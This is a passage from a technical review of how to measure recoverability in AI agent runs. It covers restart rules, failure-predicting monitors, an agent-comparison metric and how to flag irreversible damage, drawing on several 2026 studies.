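| Find the step that lost a run | Drops in V along the run | graded |
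| Compare agents | Success rate from the same saved states | graded, after a binary sort |
| Flag permanent damage | Proof that P\* = 0 | binary |
| Score steps for training | Gain or loss of each action in V | graded |

### Stopping or restarting a run

Restarting pays when a fresh attempt with the steps that remain is more likely to succeed than carrying on. Shen and colleagues estimated the chance of a fresh start from the agent's eight original runs of each task, as the share that succeeded within that many steps. They define the restart point as the first step where this chance exceeds V by at least 0.10. They then calculated how often a random run of the tasks in their study would succeed under different rules:

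| Rule | Expected success |
|---|---|
| Never restart | 0.44 |
| Restart at the restart point | 0.57 |
| Restart at the decisive step | 0.56 |
| Restart at the certified point of no return | 0.53 |
| Restart at a judge's "first mistake" | 0.36 to 0.41 |
| Always restart at step 10 | 0.37 |

The certified point of no return is the closest thing here to a binary "lost" label. Waiting for it before starting a new attempt loses about a third of the gain, because fewer steps are left.

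The comparison favors the rules based on V over the judges. Shen and colleagues had curves only for failed runs, so they assumed that these rules never restart a run that was going to succeed, but they did penalize the judges for false alarms. The two GPT-6 models marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, and each restart of such a run lost 0.46 on average. Since 44% of runs succeed, false alarms lowered their scores by about 0.44 × 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.16. Without this penalty, GPT-6.1 Sol's labels would have scored about 0.56 instead of 0.40, so their main problem was false alarms on successful runs.

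A live check avoids part of this problem. Shen and colleagues took the 30 failed runs that had a restart point, at step 7 on average, and started eight fresh runs for each with the remaining steps. Of these 240 runs, 39% succeeded, against an estimated 26% for continuing. Restarting was therefore the better choice, even though the original runs were still recoverable by any binary standard. A rule of stopping only when success is impossible would have let all of them continue.

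The true advantage of a fresh start is probably smaller than 13 points. Choosing steps where a fresh start looks much better than continuing favors those where luck raised the fresh-start estimate or lowered the estimate for continuing. New runs corrected the fresh-start estimate from 45% to 39%, but the 26% for continuing apparently comes from the original curves, so it is probably still too low.

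### Predictors that stop runs early

Measuring V takes hundreds of continuations, so a working controller has to predict failure instead. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model to monitor coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The model reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. Its training data included the outcome of each run and the share of the originally failing tests that passed after each edit. They set the alarm threshold based on the share of successful runs they were willing to interrupt.

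With that share at 5%, the monitor caught 30.5% of Qwen3.6-27B's failing runs and saved 20.4% of the tokens. At 25%, it caught 68.3% and saved 49.0%, but 41% of the runs it stopped would have succeeded.

Wang and colleagues then restarted the stopped runs with a fresh budget in two ways. A cold restart begins from nothing. The other drops the old history, which may have led the agent astray, but keeps possibly useful work by offering the agent its earlier code edits to inspect, apply or ignore. Out of every 100 runs at the 25% setting, the alarm stopped about 23 that would have failed and 16 that would have succeeded. The changes in the table follow from the published rates.

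| | Cold restart | Restart with edits offered |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs rescued | +4.6 | +6.6 |
| Successful runs spoiled | −4.4 | −1.4 |
| Success rate (66.6% without a monitor) | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

The same monitor was therefore nearly useless with one kind of restart and useful with the other. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give the general rule. Let p be the agent's failure rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that an intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. The success rate changes by

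p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). For the cold restart, r is about 0.138 and d about 0.066, so the agent has to fail more than 32% of the time for restarts to help. It failed 33.4% of the time. With the edits on offer, the break-even failure rate drops to about 10%.

Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic of the same size that predicted failure with an AUC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its history. On HotPotQA, a question-answering test, even the least harmful version cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to 38.5%, and the best version for GLM-4.7 left its rate unchanged at 70.3%. Qwen-3-8B's success rate was 57% with no intervention, 51% with the critic, and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random moments. Most of the harm evidently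 came from interrupting the agent, whether or not the alarm was right.

Perfectly predicting which runs would fail would not have helped much. Intervening only in those runs raised success by 4 to 8 points, while picking the better of two complete runs with perfect hindsight raised it by 7 to 11.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating p, r and d on about 50 tasks before switching a monitor on. Their pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, gave p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56, which put the threshold at 0.82. The rule correctly predicted a gain, which was 2.8 points in the full test. But an agent that succeeds 11% of the time solves only about five of 50 tasks, so the pilot's estimate of d is very rough.

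A low prediction can also mean that the task is hard, in which case a fresh start has poor odds too. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied 2,840 runs from seven models, all still going after 20 steps. A score based only on how many other models had failed the same task reached an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors that read the run reached 0.62 to 0.63. Adding those predictors to task difficulty and model identity changed the AUROC by a negligible amount in all 18 versions tested. In a separate set of repeated runs, 42% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between attempts by the same model at the same task, so retries could help, but the predictors didn't identify which attempts to retry.

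*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found that, with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early became worthwhile once the monitor's within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55.

Monitors do better when they can learn from other attempts at the same task. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) convert each action and output into a vector, and a small network, Precog-RM, condenses these into a single vector for the whole run. For a new task, they compute one average vector from a few successful runs and another from a few failed runs, then classify a run by which average is closer. On partial runs with a confidence threshold of 0.9, Precog-RM stopped 45% of the runs on a customer-service benchmark, classified 84% of those correctly, and saved 20%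 of the steps. On a medical-diagnosis benchmark, it was close to chance at every threshold. The method needs both successful and failed runs of the same task, which a training program has but a user with a single new task does not.

A proof that P\* = 0 is the only kind of alarm that cannot ruin a run that would have succeeded. With such a proof, d = 0 in the formula above, so acting on it never lowers the success rate. But these proofs are rarely available, and waiting for one means continuing many runs that are worth abandoning.

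### Finding the step that lost a run

For finding the step to blame for a failed run, the binary definition works only where actions can be irreversible, as when a click on a website places an order. If the environment is also deterministic, the step to look for is the first fatal step that Ishmam and Marino describe. In a code repository, an agent can undo almost any edit, so P\* stays at 1 until the agent submits its answer or runs out of steps. Under the binary definition, the last step is then to blame for nearly every failed run.

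Drops in V locate the loss earlier. When a failure is gradual, it is better to report how much of the loss occurred at each of several steps, because continuations seldom identify a single decisive step.

V shows where this agent should have restarted, but it does not reveal the agent's habitual errors. Correcting those errors requires comparing V with P\* or with a stronger agent's success rate from the same state.

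### Comparing agents

The V values of two agents, each measured at points in its own runs, can't be compared because the agents reach different states. A strong agent fails mostly on tasks that are hard for it, so its failed runs may look more hopeless than a weak agent's. In the curves Shen and colleagues measured, the weaker agent had the longer gap between the decisive step and the point of no return, but that doesn't show it is better at recovering.

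Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose a single measure for agents whose tool calls sometimes fail, the expected recovery regret (ERR). A step incurs a loss of 1 if it ends with an unresolved tool failure, plus a smaller amount for the tokens used, and each later step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If L(π) is the expected total loss of policy π and π\* is the policy with the smallest loss under the same faults, then

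ERR(π) = L(π) − L(π\*)

Like P\*, this compares an agent with the best possible play. Since nobody knows π\*, Vuddanti and Chittiprolu claim a law that predicts ERR from quantities anyone can measure. The efficiency score is ES = RR / (1 + 0.5C), where RR is the share of runs that succeed and C is the token cost as a fraction of the most expensive run. The law is

ERR ≈ (1 − ES) / (1 − 0.9) = 10 × (1 − ES)

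In a comparison of five ways of handling failed calls, the ERR predicted from ES was always within 5% of the observed value. The weakest method had an ES of 0.312, a predicted ERR of 6.88 and an observed ERR of 7.17. The strongest had an ES of 0.814, a predicted ERR of 1.86 and an observed ERR of 1.87.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu measured observed regret against the best method they tested, so that method should have a regret of exactly 0, but the lowest value in their tables is 1.87. Either they used a different reference or the observed values don't follow the stated definition. The four benchmarks also barely test a relationship, since ES lies between 0.813 and 0.816 on all of them. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu acknowledge that the shared reference may explain part of the close fit, and that they have not repeated the measurement with a different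 one.

The law also has a problem in principle, because it predicts regret, a relative measure, from ES, an absolute one. In state D of the five-state example, every policy fails. ES is 0, so the law predicts the largest possible regret, 10, although no agent could do noticeably better. The derivation gives an upper limit on ERR, which would hold here, but the law uses that limit as a prediction. An agent that meets many unavoidable dead ends would therefore get a poor score. Testing every agent under the same faults and reporting RR and C directly gives the useful part of the measure without the law.

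The better way to handle agent-relative success rates is to test every agent from the same states. Researchers save a set of checkpoints, start every agent from each one with the same number of steps, and compare the success rates, as Dokme and colleagues did with 12 models. This makes the comparison fairer, although each rate is still a value of V.

The source of the checkpoints and the history they contain can still favor some agents over others. If all the checkpoints come from one agent's failed runs, the comparison is biased against that agent, because the states were selected for its failures. Drawing checkpoints from several agents reduces this bias. An agent may also do worse when a checkpoint contains another model's history instead of its own. Running each agent with and without that history would show how much this matters.

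The binary definition separates checkpoints that are provably lost from the rest. If 20 of 100 checkpoints are provably lost, an agent that succeeds from 40 has a success rate of 50% on the other 80, and its failures on those are better evidence of its ability. Where someone has also demonstrated a fix, P\* is known without estimating anyone's best play, an advantage ERR lacks.

### Flagging permanent damage

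The binary definition is better for deciding whether an agent has done something that nobody can undo. Its answer doesn't depend on which agent is in control, so it still holds when a better agent takes over, and a checker can verify it from the rules.

A verdict based on V can change when the agent changes. Shen and colleagues ran each of their two agents eight times on the same 150 tasks. The weaker agent never solved 65 of them and the stronger one never solved 28, so the stronger agent solved at least 37 tasks that the weaker one never did. All 150 are real bugs that the projects' developers fixed, so P\* is presumably 1 at the start of every task. A list of "unrecoverable" states compiled with the weaker agent would have been out of date as soon as the stronger one replaced it.

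V may also stay the same when an agent does damage. An agent that pays a bill twice may still pass the task's test, so its chance of success never falls. V can also drop when there is no damage, as it did when the Matplotlib agent's chance of success fell sharply after a file search that changed nothing. An alarm based on V would therefore alert an operator to the search but not to the duplicate payment.

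Whether an outcome is permanent depends on the permitted actions. A certificate that an agent cannot delete an order does not cover an administrator with a backup, and it no longer holds if the developers add a delete function. If the rules are unavailable, the right label is "unknown", and the operator has to decide whether to treat unknown as dangerous. For an action that sends money or deletes records, asking a person first is usually a small burden compared with the harm from a mistake.

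The binary label should not decide alone which risks are acceptable, because it counts near-dead ends as recoverable.

### Scoring steps for training

Training makes an agent's better actions more likely, so each action needs a score relative to what the agent does now, which is the gain or loss Q(s, a) − V(s). In a repository, binary labels would give almost every step the same score, because nearly every state is recoverable. Scores based on P\* are also risky early in training, because they reward an action like Careful before the agent can handle the state it leads to.

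Scores based on V miss habitual errors. They also have to be measured again as the agent changes, and at 331 continuations per run, this takes far too much compute for routine training.

Gill and colleagues tested an approach that uses fewer resources and scores whole runs. They trained the agent with GRPO, which has it attempt each task several times and rewards each run relative to the others in its group. Precog-RM stopped runs whose outcome it could predict confidently and used the prediction as the reward. The agent, Qwen3-8B, solved 20.8% of the customer-service test tasks before training. The result for each setting below is an average over three training runs.

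| Setting | Training compute saved | Tasks solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | none | 35.0% ± 3.6 |
| Threshold 0.8, a quarter of runs always finish | 10.1% | 35.6% ± 2.1 |
| Threshold 0.8, example runs collected in advance | 47.3% | 31.9% ± 3.7 |
| Threshold 0.7, example runs collected in advance | 63.0% | 28.3% ± 3.4 |

Gill and colleagues describe performance as comparable with the 47.3% saving, since the result is within one standard deviation of normal training. But the method kept only 78% of the improvement, and three training runs per setting are too few to tell whether the loss is real. All the steps of a run share its reward, so the method doesn't identify which step helped. If a proof shows that a run is in a dead end, a training program can stop it and assign a reward of 0 with no risk of a wrong label.

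### What to report

A reader can check a claim about recoverability if the report gives:

1. The target, and whether it means undoing an error, finishing the task or both.
2. The permitted actions, including whether resetting the environment or cutting back the history counts.
3. The policy: the best possible one, or a named agent with its model version, scaffold and sampling settings.
4. The number of steps left, and whether the agent keeps its history.
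5. The evidence for each verdict: a proof, a demonstrated fix, or k successes in n continuations with an interval. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown".
6. Any threshold, with the result at a second threshold.
7. How the researchers chose the runs and states, and how many they dropped.
8. For a monitor, its score within single tasks, and the agent's success rate with the monitor on and off.

One run that Shen and colleagues measured illustrates the two kinds of report. Qwen3.6-27B was trying to fix a proxy bug in Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. At step 24 it attributed the bug to a security change in Python's address parser, and at step 25 it wrote a script to test that idea. It first edited the library at step 35 and submitted a wrong fix at step 61. In both reports, success means passing the benchmark's tests within 100 steps.

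| | Graded report | Binary report |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | This agent, with its history | Best possible |
| After step 24 | 0.38 (6 of 16, 95% interval 0.18 to 0.61) | Recoverable |
| After step 25 | 0.08 (2 of 24, 95% interval 0.02 to 0.26) | Recoverable |
| After step 35 | 0.06 (1 of 16) | Recoverable |
| Point of no return | Step 29, for a threshold of 0.15 | Probably the submission at step 61 |
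| Evidence | 360 continuations over the whole run | One success from step 35; no proof for later steps |

The success from step 35 shows that every earlier state was also recoverable, because the recorded run leads from each of them to step 35. It also casts some doubt on the graded point of no return, since 1 success in 16 is, on its own, compatible with a chance of success as high as 0.24. For the steps after 35, the binary classification depends on the argument that the agent could still have undone its edits. Replaying the run to step 60, applying the developers' fix and running the tests could settle whether that classification is right.
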